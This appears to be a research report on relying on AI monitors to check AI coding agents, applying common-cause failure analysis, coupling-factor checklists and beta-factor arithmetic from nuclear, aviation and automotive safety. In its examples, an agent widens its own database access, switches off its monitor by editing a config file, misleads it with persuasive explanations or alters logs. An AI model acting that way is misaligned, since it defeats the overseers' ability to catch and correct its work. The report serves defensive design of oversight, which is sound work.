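# Depending on an AI System to Limit the Failures of That Same AI System

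## What it means to depend on an AI to limit its own failures

AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks on their own. They write and run code, search the web, send messages and change files. Because they sometimes do the wrong thing, the companies that run them put checks around them. For ordinary software, the check might be a test, an access rule or a colleague who signs off the work. For AI agents, it is increasingly another AI model, often from the same developer and sometimes a copy of the same model. Safety engineers have long known that a check protects people only if it still works when the thing it checks has failed, and that two copies of one design may well fail together.

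In this report, the guarded system is the AI system whose failures people want to catch, repair or contain. A safeguard is an AI, a fixed program or a person that does this. The safeguard depends on the guarded system to the extent that a failure of the guarded system makes the safeguard more likely to fail. A company can create this dependence unintentionally by buying its coding agent from one vendor and its code reviewer from another, without knowing that both products run on the same model.

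In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, described how people now monitor AI systems at work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Good monitoring detects mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and triggers either an automated safeguard or a human review. Traditional security and network monitoring are still useful, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight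 of the agents that AI developers run internally, and notes that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

### A coding agent and its reviewer

A company might use a coding agent to maintain the program behind its online shop. An employee gives the agent a task, such as letting customers correct a delivery address after they have paid. The agent reads the existing code, writes a change, runs some tests and submits the change with a short explanation. An AI monitor then reviews it. A monitor is a safeguard that examines the guarded system's actions or reasoning and gives a verdict. This one reads the task, the change and the explanation, then either holds the change for an engineer or approves it, in which case it reaches customers without any person having read it.

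The agent fails when it submits a change that should not be released. The change might contain a bug, open a security hole, or run perfectly but not do what the employee wanted. The last case is common. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports from the open-source project Apache DataFusion that much AI-generated code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or patches a symptom. The agent might also fail by taking a step that nobody authorised, such as widening its own access to the customer database to finish the task.

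The monitor fails when it approves a change of that kind, or when it gives no verdict by the time the company needs one. Blocking a sound change is a less serious failure, which takes up some of an engineer's time. The arrangement works if the monitor stops a bad change the agent has written, so customers are harmed only when both fail on the same change.

Meta runs something close to this, with more layers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that does well-defined tasks such as removing dead code. The agent writes each change in an isolated environment, checks it and submits it. A machine-learning model then scores how likely the change is to cause trouble in production. Next, a language-model reviewer reads what the code does and denies automatic approval if it finds any sign of risk. Fixed validation checks come last.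 A change that passes every step can go live without human review. The dependence is easier to see in the shop's case because its AI reviewer is the only barrier, which is never true at Meta.

### Monitoring, repair and incident response

A company may give an AI safeguard any of three jobs: monitoring, repair and incident response. A monitor, such as an AI that reviews changes before release, detects failures and, where it has the power, blocks them. Repair means changing the guarded system or its output to remove a fault. For example, the shop's engineers find that the new address form rejects foreign postcodes, and they ask an AI to fix it. Incident response begins once harm has occurred. If the change has overwritten the addresses on old orders, somebody has to work out what happened, stop it from spreading and restore the records, and an AI may do part or all of that. Outside investigators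 used AI in this way after the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, which Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributes to OpenAI models acting autonomously during safety testing. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators used AI to read the agents' records.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) divides the field differently, into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. These categories follow the life of a model and are about finding things out. This report treats repair as a separate category because an AI that repairs a system alters it, and so can introduce a new fault.

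In practice, the jobs overlap. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, found that AI reviewers criticize a weakness and propose a fix in the same comment more often than human reviewers do. It also found that adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity. A company that thinks it has installed a monitor may therefore have installed a repairer too, and if the monitor then reviews a fix it proposed, it is also the guarded system.

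### How alike the two systems are

"Another AI checks it" can describe many arrangements, so it helps to distinguish five degrees of sameness between the AI and its checker, using the shop as the example.

| Degree of sameness | Who reviews the coding agent's change |
|---|---|
| Same running instance | The agent itself, in the session in which it wrote the change |
| Another copy of the model | A fresh session of the same model, without the agent's working history |
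| Same model family | A different model, perhaps a smaller one, that descends from the same base model or the same developer's training process |
| Same supplier | A model of separate descent that the same company provides |
| Unrelated model | A model that a different company developed from a different base and runs on its own service |

A same-model monitor is a reviewer that is another copy of the guarded model. Unlike the same running instance, it does not carry over the train of thought that led the agent astray, but it has the same training and so presumably many of the same blind spots. Models at the "unrelated" end of the table may not be fully independent either, since two companies may well have trained their models on much of the same public text.

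Published accounts of current practice are often vague about which row they describe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the trade publication LeadDev, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The reviewer could be the same instance, a fresh copy, or the same product running a different model. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in the result. Still, products on the market make the arrangements in the upper rows easy to adopt. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review proposed code changes. A team that writes its code with Anthropic's Claude and reviews it with Claude Ship uses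 the same supplier for both, and perhaps the same model.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A safeguard can fail by giving a wrong answer or by being unavailable when people need it. For a monitor, the dangerous wrong answer is a miss, where it approves a bad change. For a repairer, it is a fix that leaves the fault in place or creates a new one. In incident response, it is a false account of what happened that people then act on. These wrong answers come without a warning. After a miss, for example, the shop's records show an approved change, just as they would if the monitor had been right.

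Unavailability is usually easier to notice. The supplier's service may go down, the company may reach its usage limit, the model may refuse the task, or the verdict may arrive after the damage is done. How much this matters depends on what happens by default. If the shop releases nothing without an approval, an outage at the supplier does little more than delay new features, and it probably stops the coding agent too. If unreviewed changes go out after a time limit, the same outage removes the protection.

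Repair and incident response have no such safe default. By the time the shop needs them, the faulty change is live and customers' addresses are wrong, and pausing everything won't correct them. An outage that takes down both the agent and its repairer is therefore serious for these two jobs, but only a nuisance for the other one. The company then needs a fallback, a way to carry on or recover without the AI, such as a stored copy of the previous version and an engineer who knows how to restore it.

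### Common-cause and cascading failure

Safety engineers distinguish between two ways a system and its safeguard can fail together. The same cause may make both fail, or the failure of one may cause the other to fail.

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. If someone plugs two alarm clocks into the same socket and the power fails overnight, neither rings. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give flooding and loss of cooling as industrial causes. They distinguish this from common-mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design, but note that one event can be both. They also suggest that the concept could help assess the strength of guardrails around AI models. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent it checks is a clear candidate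 for this kind of assessment. If training has left the model with a mistaken idea of how a payment library handles refunds, the agent will write code that contains the mistake and the monitor may well approve it.

A cascading failure is a failure in one component that makes another fail. For example, if four people are carrying a wardrobe downstairs and one loses their grip, the extra weight may be more than the other three can hold. McDermid and colleagues describe a more serious case from aviation, in which an engine bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines as well as losing thrust. In the shop, the coding agent might switch off the monitor by altering a configuration file that the monitor's service relies on. It might also submit a wrong but persuasive explanation with its change, which the monitor accepts instead of reading the code closely. The monitor could fail in these ways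 even if it were an unrelated model from another company, so using a different model does not prevent cascades. The risk depends on whether the agent's output or actions can reach the monitor and degrade it.

### Why developers use AI safeguards all the same

People could do the checking instead, and in many places they still do. In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. But reviewers have more and more code to check. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta the amount of code in each change landed by a human more than doubled in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of that rise. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. At Apache DataFusion, the number of proposed changes awaiting a decision rose from about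 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and Lamb found one account that had submitted twelve of them in under three hours.

The software engineer Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents write code faster than a senior engineer can read it, and Osmani now uses coding agents to sort the queue of changes that coding agents have produced. Speed would matter even if there were little to review, because a monitor has to assess an action before it takes effect to be able to stop it, and an agent that waits a day for each approval is much less useful.

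The judgement also takes skill. Only 26% of the LeadDev respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system. Monitoring a live system is a specialised skill too, and Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, points out that junior engineers need years to learn it. Congdon also quotes a team at Anthropic that assigns a separate instance of Claude to each component of its software to check the logs for anything strange. The team kept its conventional alerts as well.

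Companies also tend toward the upper rows of the table because they need a skilled reviewer. A reviewer that can follow the work of a very capable agent probably has to be quite capable too, and few companies make such models. A developer whose best model is still unreleased may have no other model as capable.

Cost is another reason to have an AI system review its own work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median respondent to a survey of 2,590 developers spends six to ten hours a week on review. An AI reviewer can take on more work without the company hiring and training another engineer, and reusing a model the company already pays for avoids the work of integrating a second one.

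These reasons explain why people adopt the practice better than they justify it. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty with the volume of changes, though the teams under the most pressure may have been the quickest to adopt it. Meta's results look much stronger. Changes that went through its automated process were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But the process is meant for low-risk changes and screens out the others before approval, so the gap would probably be large even if the AI reviewer contributed little.

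Any such average can also mislead, because most changes are presumably sound. A monitor that approved every change could still show a low overall rate of incidents. The shop's owner needs to know how the monitor behaves on the bad changes. In those cases, the agent's training, information or instructions have already caused the agent to fail, and anything the monitor shares with the agent may cause the monitor to fail too. To evaluate any arrangement of this kind, we should therefore ask how likely the safeguard is to work given that the guarded system has just failed.

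## Listing what the safeguard shares with the system it guards

Before the shop's engineers can judge how likely the monitor is to work when the coding agent has just failed, they need to know what the two have in common. Safety engineers find this out with a common-cause analysis. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use to review digital control systems, traces the concern to early 1969, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-cause failures. Engineers can begin the analysis without any probabilities, but they need to know well how the parts fit together.

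### The analysis step by step

The analyst starts by naming the components that should back each other up. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guideline on common-cause failures, calls them a common-cause component group. According to a later NRC report, the members are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. In the shop, the group is the coding agent and its monitor. Unlike two redundant pumps, they do different jobs, but a bad change reaches customers only if both fail, so the same analysis applies.

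The boundary between components is not always obvious. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NRC, 1994) divides a system into blocks. A block is the smallest part for which one can credibly assume that internal failures will not spread to other equipment. Two programs on one computer hardly qualify as separate blocks if only the operating system keeps them apart. By that test, a monitor is in the same block as the agent if it runs on the agent's machine and reads its settings from a file the agent can edit.

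The next step is to list the coupling factors, the shared properties through which one cause can affect all the components. NUREG/CR-5485 covers factors in the design and quality of the equipment, in how people operate and maintain it, and in its surroundings. The agent and monitor might share a model, a supplier account and the engineer who set them both up. A factor belongs on the list even if something already protects against it. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, a joint report by the aviation authorities of Brazil, the EU, the US and Canada, recommends recording every susceptibility first and giving credit for protections later. It also warns against entries that are too broad or too detailed. The entry "AI reviewer" is too broad because it doesn't show the model, the prompt, the connection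 to the code and the rule that turns the reviewer's verdict into a release. If the entries are too detailed, each looks harmless and the analyst misses how they interact.

A shared property does no harm until something causes a failure through it, so the analyst looks for such causes. An expired payment card could cause failures through a shared account, and a mistaken idea of how refunds work could cause them through a shared model. Nobody can list every possible software error, and Preckshot considers the attempt unnecessary. Instead, the analyst assumes that all identical blocks fail together and produce the most harmful credible outputs, then traces the consequences. For the shop, this means assuming that the model is wrong about a change both as author and as reviewer, then looking for anything else that would stop the change. Wrong answers deserve as much attention as missing ones.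 The NRC notes that a partial response with a false indication of success may take an operator longer to correct than no response.

Finally, the engineers remove each coupling factor or justify leaving it. For example, the shop could give the monitor its own supplier account but keep the shared engineer because a colleague tests the result. The Certification Management Team expects manufacturers to record any remaining exposure, the further protections they considered, and why they did not adopt them. It also expects them to update the analysis when the design changes. AI systems could require frequent updates, since a supplier may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

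### What four industries require

A company that wants to install a digital control system in a US nuclear plant must analyse each common-cause failure it postulates, and the NRC's staff review the analysis. The company must show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate each failure, or that the failure is not significant for risk. Otherwise it must provide a diverse means of protection and document why the same cause is unlikely to defeat that too. The control room also needs independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions, unless the plant achieves a similar level of safety in another way.

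The NRC lets a company rule out a common-cause failure on the grounds that its system has diverse parts only if those parts share no power supplies, memory or communications modules whose failure could defeat the safety function. They also cannot share maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Testing can also rule out a common-cause failure, but only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. No language model could be tested that thoroughly, because the number of texts it might receive is far too large.

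Preckshot distinguishes six kinds of diversity (human, design, software, functional, signal and equipment) and ranks the ways of achieving each. For equipment, the ranking from best to worst is fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers, fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer, the same design from different manufacturers, and different versions of one design. If this order applies to AI, a reviewer from another company that runs on the agent's own model protects the shop less than a fundamentally different model from the agent's developer. The order may not fully apply, because one developer's models can share much more of their training than two computer designs share of their circuits. Preckshot also insists that diversity is no substitute for independence, and assumes that diverse components will fail together if they depend on each other.

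Aviation starts from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes an acceptable way to show compliance with the regulation that contains this rule, though not the only one. SAE's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), from an engineering standards body, gives manufacturers more detailed guidelines. The aviation method comprises three common-cause analyses:

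- Zonal safety analysis examines equipment that sits in the same part of the aircraft.
- Particular risks analysis considers events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, which can damage several systems at once.
- Common mode analysis checks whether components that the other safety calculations treat as independent really are, given possible errors in their specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance.

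United Airlines Flight 232 shows why location is analyzed separately. In 1989 the DC-10's tail engine burst, and the fragments and forces disabled all three hydraulic systems. More than a hundred people died. The systems were separate, but their lines ran close together near the engine.

The Certification Management Team addresses development errors, which are closer to the problem with AI. The team considers it crucial that the same development error could not affect both a function and its monitor, including any response the monitor triggers. A system needs both careful development, to reduce the number of errors, and a design that tolerates the errors that remain. The shop could therefore buy a better model for both roles and see fewer bad changes, while its monitor remained just as poor at catching the rest.

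For road vehicles, ISO 26262 requires an analysis of dependent failures, a term that covers both common-cause and cascading failures. The standard separates two properties that people easily confuse. Two components have freedom from interference if neither can make the other fail in a way that violates a safety requirement. They have independence if, in addition, no common cause can make both fail in such a way. A same-model monitor on a locked-down server, which reads only the code, may be largely free from interference by the agent, but it is not independent of it. An unrelated model that accepts the agent's explanation at face value has neither property. (ISO 26262 also uses "independence" for the organisational separation of reviewers from developers.)

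The automotive standard also lets suppliers analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice because the possible uses vary so much. A supplier that wanted to advertise its AI reviewer as independent would have the same difficulty, because the reviewer's independence depends on which agent the customer pairs it with.

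The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in industries such as chemicals, as a "horizontal" standard, meaning that it applies to a technology wherever people use it. Suppose a boiler's temperature controller and its emergency shutdown system read the same sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low value, the controller keeps heating and the shutdown system doesn't activate. Under IEC 61508, designers can count protective systems as independent only if the systems are sufficiently unlikely to fail at the same time. Among other things, the systems should use different approaches and technologies, and should not share parts, support services, or maintenance and test procedures that could disable them all. An annex to the standard provides a scored checklist of such points for estimating the beta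 factor, the proportion of failures that have a common cause.

### A checklist for AI safeguards

These standards come from work on conventional hardware and software, so the coupling factors need to be adapted somewhat for AI. The eleven below cover most of what an AI safeguard can share with the system it guards.

1. Base model and weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Two copies with the same weights have the same gaps in knowledge, and any harmful tendency that training produced in one is in the other too. Ask each supplier for the exact model, its version and the base model it descends from, and for notice before any of these change. The brand is not enough. Preckshot gives the example of two suppliers who relabel and sell the same manufacturer's circuit boards.

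2. Training data. Two developers may have trained their models on the same public code, including the same insecure examples. Published descriptions of training data are a start, but they rarely go into enough detail. It is more informative to give both models a set of known faults of the kind the company fears and count the ones that both miss.

3. Distillation. This means training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on the teacher's mistakes and habits even if the two models come from different companies. Ask whether the safeguard's developer used outputs from the guarded model or its family, directly or through a bought dataset.

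4. Graders used in training. A grader is the person, program or model that scores a model's answers during training. If it gave high scores to code that passed the tests without solving the problem, one model may have learned to write such code and another to approve it. Suppliers may be able to tell you whether the two models had graders in common. Otherwise, test the monitor on tidy, plausible changes that pass their tests but do the wrong thing.

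5. Prompts. The task description usually goes to both the agent and the monitor. If the employee who wrote it left out that customers abroad have different postcodes, the agent will build the wrong form and the monitor will find that it matches the request. Compare the two prompts and mark any text that appears in both. Rewording doesn't help much. The Certification Management Team does not accept the same requirement in a different format as an independent one. Someone should write down separately what the result must do.

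6. The evidence read. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation or test report can inherit a false statement from it. Both systems may also read a web page or document that contains an error or a malicious instruction. For each item the monitor reads, find out who or what could have written it. Then give the monitor at least one evidence source that the agent cannot alter, such as test results from a clean machine.

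7. Tools and credentials. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give a program access to other systems. If the agent's key also opens the monitor's settings, a careless edit can switch the monitor off, and a faulty test tool that both use will mislead both. List what each account can do, and confirm on a test system that the agent's account cannot change the monitor or approve a release.

8. Logs that the guarded system can write to. The agent might delete entries, record an action wrongly or produce so much text that the important line is hard to find. A separate service should record the agent's actions in a store that the agent cannot edit. Compare a sample of the agent's own log with that record.

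9. Hosting and API provider. An API is the interface through which a company's software calls a model on somebody else's computers. An outage, an unpaid bill or a usage limit can stop both systems at once. Ask suppliers which cloud company they use, because two of them may rent machines in the same data centre. Then disconnect the monitor on a test system and see whether changes wait or go through.

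10. Provider usage filters. Many providers screen requests and refuse those that look dangerous. A change with a serious security hole, or a piece of malware that got in through a code library, may look dangerous enough for the filter to stop the monitor from reading it. Send the monitor realistic examples and make sure that a refusal holds the change for an engineer.

11. The people or AI that built the safeguard. An engineer who never thought of refunds will leave them out of both the agent's instructions and the monitor's. The problem is worse if the coding agent wrote the monitor's software, since a fault in the agent can then sit inside its own safeguard. The version history shows who, or which model, wrote each part. A person who worked on neither system should choose the test cases.

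A safeguard can also have faults that the guarded system does not share. The National Academies describe detectors that check whether a vehicle is in the conditions it was designed for. If such a detector relies on machine learning, it will make errors of its own. Finding nothing shared between a safeguard and the system it guards therefore doesn't show that the safeguard works well.

### The coding agent with two different monitors

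Suppose the shop's monitor is a fresh copy of the agent's model. It reads the task, the change, the agent's explanation and the log the agent keeps. The same engineer set up both systems, with some help from the agent, and the agent's account can edit the monitor's settings file. The shop then replaces the monitor's model with one from another supplier and changes nothing else.

| What they may share | Same-model monitor | Monitor from another supplier | Effect of the change |
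|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and weights | Identical | Different, if the supplier confirms the model's descent | Removes the factor |
| Training data | Identical | Probably overlaps, to an unknown extent | Reduces it by an unknown amount |
| Distillation | Adds nothing, as the models are identical | Possible, if one model learned from the other's outputs | Raises a new question for the supplier |
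| Graders used in training | Identical | Probably different | Probably reduces it |
| Prompts | Same task description | Same task description | None |
| Evidence read | Agent's explanation and log | Agent's explanation and log | None |
| Tools and credentials | Agent can edit the monitor's settings | Agent can edit the monitor's settings | None |
| Logs | Agent writes the log | Agent writes the log | None |
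| Hosting and API provider | Same supplier and account | Different supplier, possibly on the same cloud | Removes all or part of it |
| Provider usage filters | Same filter | Different filter, which may refuse the same changes | Reduces it by an unknown amount |
| People or AI that built it | Same engineer and agent | Same engineer and agent | None |

Changing the supplier leaves five shared items in place: the prompts, the evidence, the tools and credentials, the logs and the builders. The Certification Management Team describes a similar limit in aircraft software. If two control channels run the same program, building it with two different compilers (the tools that turn source code into a form the computer can run) protects against compiler errors, but not against errors in the source code or the requirements.

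The shop can fix all five, most of them with little effort. It can move the settings file out of the agent's reach, have a separate service keep the log, run the tests on a clean machine and ask another engineer to write the acceptance criteria. I expect a company with little time to gain more from these fixes than from a second supplier, although only the second supplier would address the shared weights.

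A second supplier can also make the service less reliable. If nothing goes live without a verdict, an outage at either company now stops releases, whereas before only one company's outages did. The Certification Management Team asks manufacturers to consider wrong behaviour and loss of function equally, so that reducing one does not increase the other. For the shop, catching more bad changes is probably worth a delayed release.

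### Why training data is the hardest entry to fill in

An engineer can test whether two machines share a power supply by switching it off and seeing whether both stop, but there is no comparable test for training data. No accepted method yet predicts from two models' training data which failures they will share. Developers seldom disclose this data in full, and even full disclosure would not be enough to identify shared failures, because two models can learn different things from the same document or the same mistake from different documents.

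Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with ordinary software. The NRC holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely digital common-cause failures are, although other methods can address their consequences. A method for scoring the diversity of nuclear control systems has existed since 2010, but the NRC notes that nobody has benchmarked it and advises against basing a decision on it alone.

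The shop can treat the gap as Preckshot treats unknown software errors, by assuming that the shared failure happens. Its engineers would write "assumed shared" in the training-data row, imagine a bad change that both models miss, and check what else would stop it. A fixed rule might block any change to the refund code without an engineer's approval, or there might be nothing. The assumption may well be too pessimistic, and NRC staff have acknowledged that uncertainties in their own modelling can overstate the potential for common-cause failure. In that case the shop would pay for checks it didn't need, so it is worth testing how often the two models miss the same faults.

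## Calculating how much protection shared causes remove

Testing how often two models miss the same faults produces a number, and the shop's engineers need to know what that number does to their customers' risk. Harm requires both the agent and its monitor to fail, so the calculation starts from

P(harm) = P(guarded system fails) × P(safeguard misses | that failure)

where the vertical bar means "given". The second factor is the conditional miss rate, the share of the guarded system's own failures that the safeguard lets through.

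Suppose the agent writes one harmful change per 1,000 tasks. To test the monitor, the engineers plant faults in sound changes, such as a deleted permission check, and find that the monitor approves 5% of the faulty changes. Multiplying the two rates gives one harmful release per 20,000 tasks. But the 5% was measured on planted faults. The agent's real failures are changes in which it misread the task or relied on a false belief about a library, and a monitor that uses the same model may well share the mistake. If the monitor misses half of these, there will be one harmful release per 2,000 tasks. At 10,000 tasks a month, that means five a month instead of one every two months.

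The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whatever the two systems share. It also covers cascading failures, since a monitor that the agent has switched off misses everything. But it counts all failures equally. A monitor that catches every misspelt label and no security holes could have a low conditional miss rate and still be nearly useless, so the shop should repeat the calculation for the kinds of failure it fears most.

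### The beta-factor model

Engineers often have to estimate joint failures before they have seen any. The usual shortcut in industry is the beta-factor model. Take two redundant channels, such as two pumps, either of which can cool a machine alone. Each fails to start with probability Q. A share β of those failures comes from causes that stop both pumps, so Q splits into a common part, βQ, and a separate part, (1−β)Q. Cooling is lost if a common cause strikes or if both pumps happen to fail separately:

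P(both fail) ≈ ((1−β)Q)² + βQ

The sum counts twice the occasions on which both things happen, but these are negligible when Q is small.

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the separate failures contribute 0.009², or 0.000081, and the common causes contribute 0.001. The total is about 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 if the pumps were independent. So if one failure in ten has a common cause, the loss of cooling is about eleven times as likely. Adding a third pump of the same kind lowers the total only to about 0.00100, compared with 0.000001 for three independent pumps.

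This formula does not directly fit the agent and its monitor because they fail at different rates, but the same idea applies. Suppose a share β of the agent's failures comes from causes that also make the monitor miss them, and that the monitor misses the rest at the planted-fault rate, m. The conditional miss rate is then β + (1−β)m. If m is 5%, a β of 0.1 raises the conditional miss rate to 14.5%, which nearly triples the harm. The 50% miss rate in the shop's example corresponds to a β of about 0.47.

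For pumps, people can estimate such shares from past failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory pick out the common-cause failures from the event reports that US nuclear plants file, as Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh describe in *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out the arithmetic for a refinement of the beta factor. Analysts count the events in which one cause made exactly two components of a group fail, then exactly three, and so on, and divide each count by the total number of failure events in the group. This lets them describe a cause that stops two pumps out of four, whereas the beta factor assumes that a common cause stops all four.

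For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1.1% of failure events involve two pumps. The figure is about 3.5% among failures with an environmental cause, so no single value is correct even for one kind of pump. New data are also becoming scarce. The database gained 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make. For digital control systems, the laboratory is still exploring whether operating records can support such estimates.

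Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI models, and starting one would be hard. A pump design can stay in service for decades, and a pump's failure to start is obvious. A supplier may replace an AI model within months, however, and the same model fails at different rates on different tasks. Its failures are also harder to notice, because a bad change that the monitor approved looks like finished work until a customer complains. An engineer who enters β = 0.1 for two AI models is therefore guessing, and should repeat the calculation with β = 0.5.

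### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Copies of a program share all its faults, so redundancy in software requires different programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people are again experimenting with multiple versions because language models have made programs cheap to write. The method relies on the hope that programmers who work separately will make unrelated mistakes.

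*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers accepted it, and they used a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

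Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. The students' backgrounds do not explain this, because every common fault the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities. Some of the faults were subtle mathematical errors. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Other students overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

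Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three former students, all advocates of the method, argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process, tested too little and chosen too small a problem. They pointed out that only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 that programmers removed before acceptance in UCLA's own experiment.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence should be judged by whether programs fail on the same input, not by whether their faults look alike. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA team had published no failure rates for its experiment and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, had not tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also rejected independence after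 testing 20 programs from four universities. The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether the tested programs failed independently. It is less clear whether the result extends to large programs by professional teams, since all these studies used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied.

They did find that redundancy helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million, given their individual failure rates. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some single versions were more reliable than some groups of three. A company that builds one system gets one particular combination of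 versions, and it can learn little from the average about whether that combination is a good one.

### Why separate work does not give separate failures

A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs could fail together even if their authors had nothing in common. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of programs that would fail on it if a great many programmers each wrote one. If we pick two programs at random and give both the input x, they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². But we do not know which input will come next, so we have to average θ² over all the inputs, and

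E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would be E[θ]² alone. The variance adds to this probability unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.1. The average is 0.0109, so a typical program fails on about 1.1% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0109², or about 0.00012. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.0010, more than eight times as high. Once one program has failed, there is a 92% chance that the input was hard, which raises the other program's chance of failing from 1.1% to 9.2%.

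The effect can be much larger in systems that need to be very reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an average program fails on one input in 5,000, and the designers want a majority vote to fail on less than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but the vote needs seventeen if inputs vary modestly in difficulty.

A monitor from an unrelated company, with no training data in common with the shop's agent, could therefore still miss many of the changes the agent gets wrong, because calculations that involve several time zones are probably harder than button labels for any model or engineer. The shop cannot use the equation to work out how many, because estimating θ for even one input would require trying a large number of separately built systems on it. The result is also an average over all the pairs the shop might have picked, and a particular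 pair can do much better or worse.

### When different methods beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats both programs as products of the same way of working. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let two methods, A and B, find different things difficult. The chance that both fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

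The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two fail together less often than independent methods would. Suppose again that a tenth of the inputs are hard for each method, with the same two values of θ.

| Which inputs are hard | Joint failures per million inputs |
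|---|---|
| The same tenth for both methods | 1,001 |
| Unrelated tenths, so that failures are independent | 119 |
| Two tenths that do not overlap | 21 |

Each method fails on 1.1% of inputs in every row, so testing the methods separately would not show which row describes the shop.

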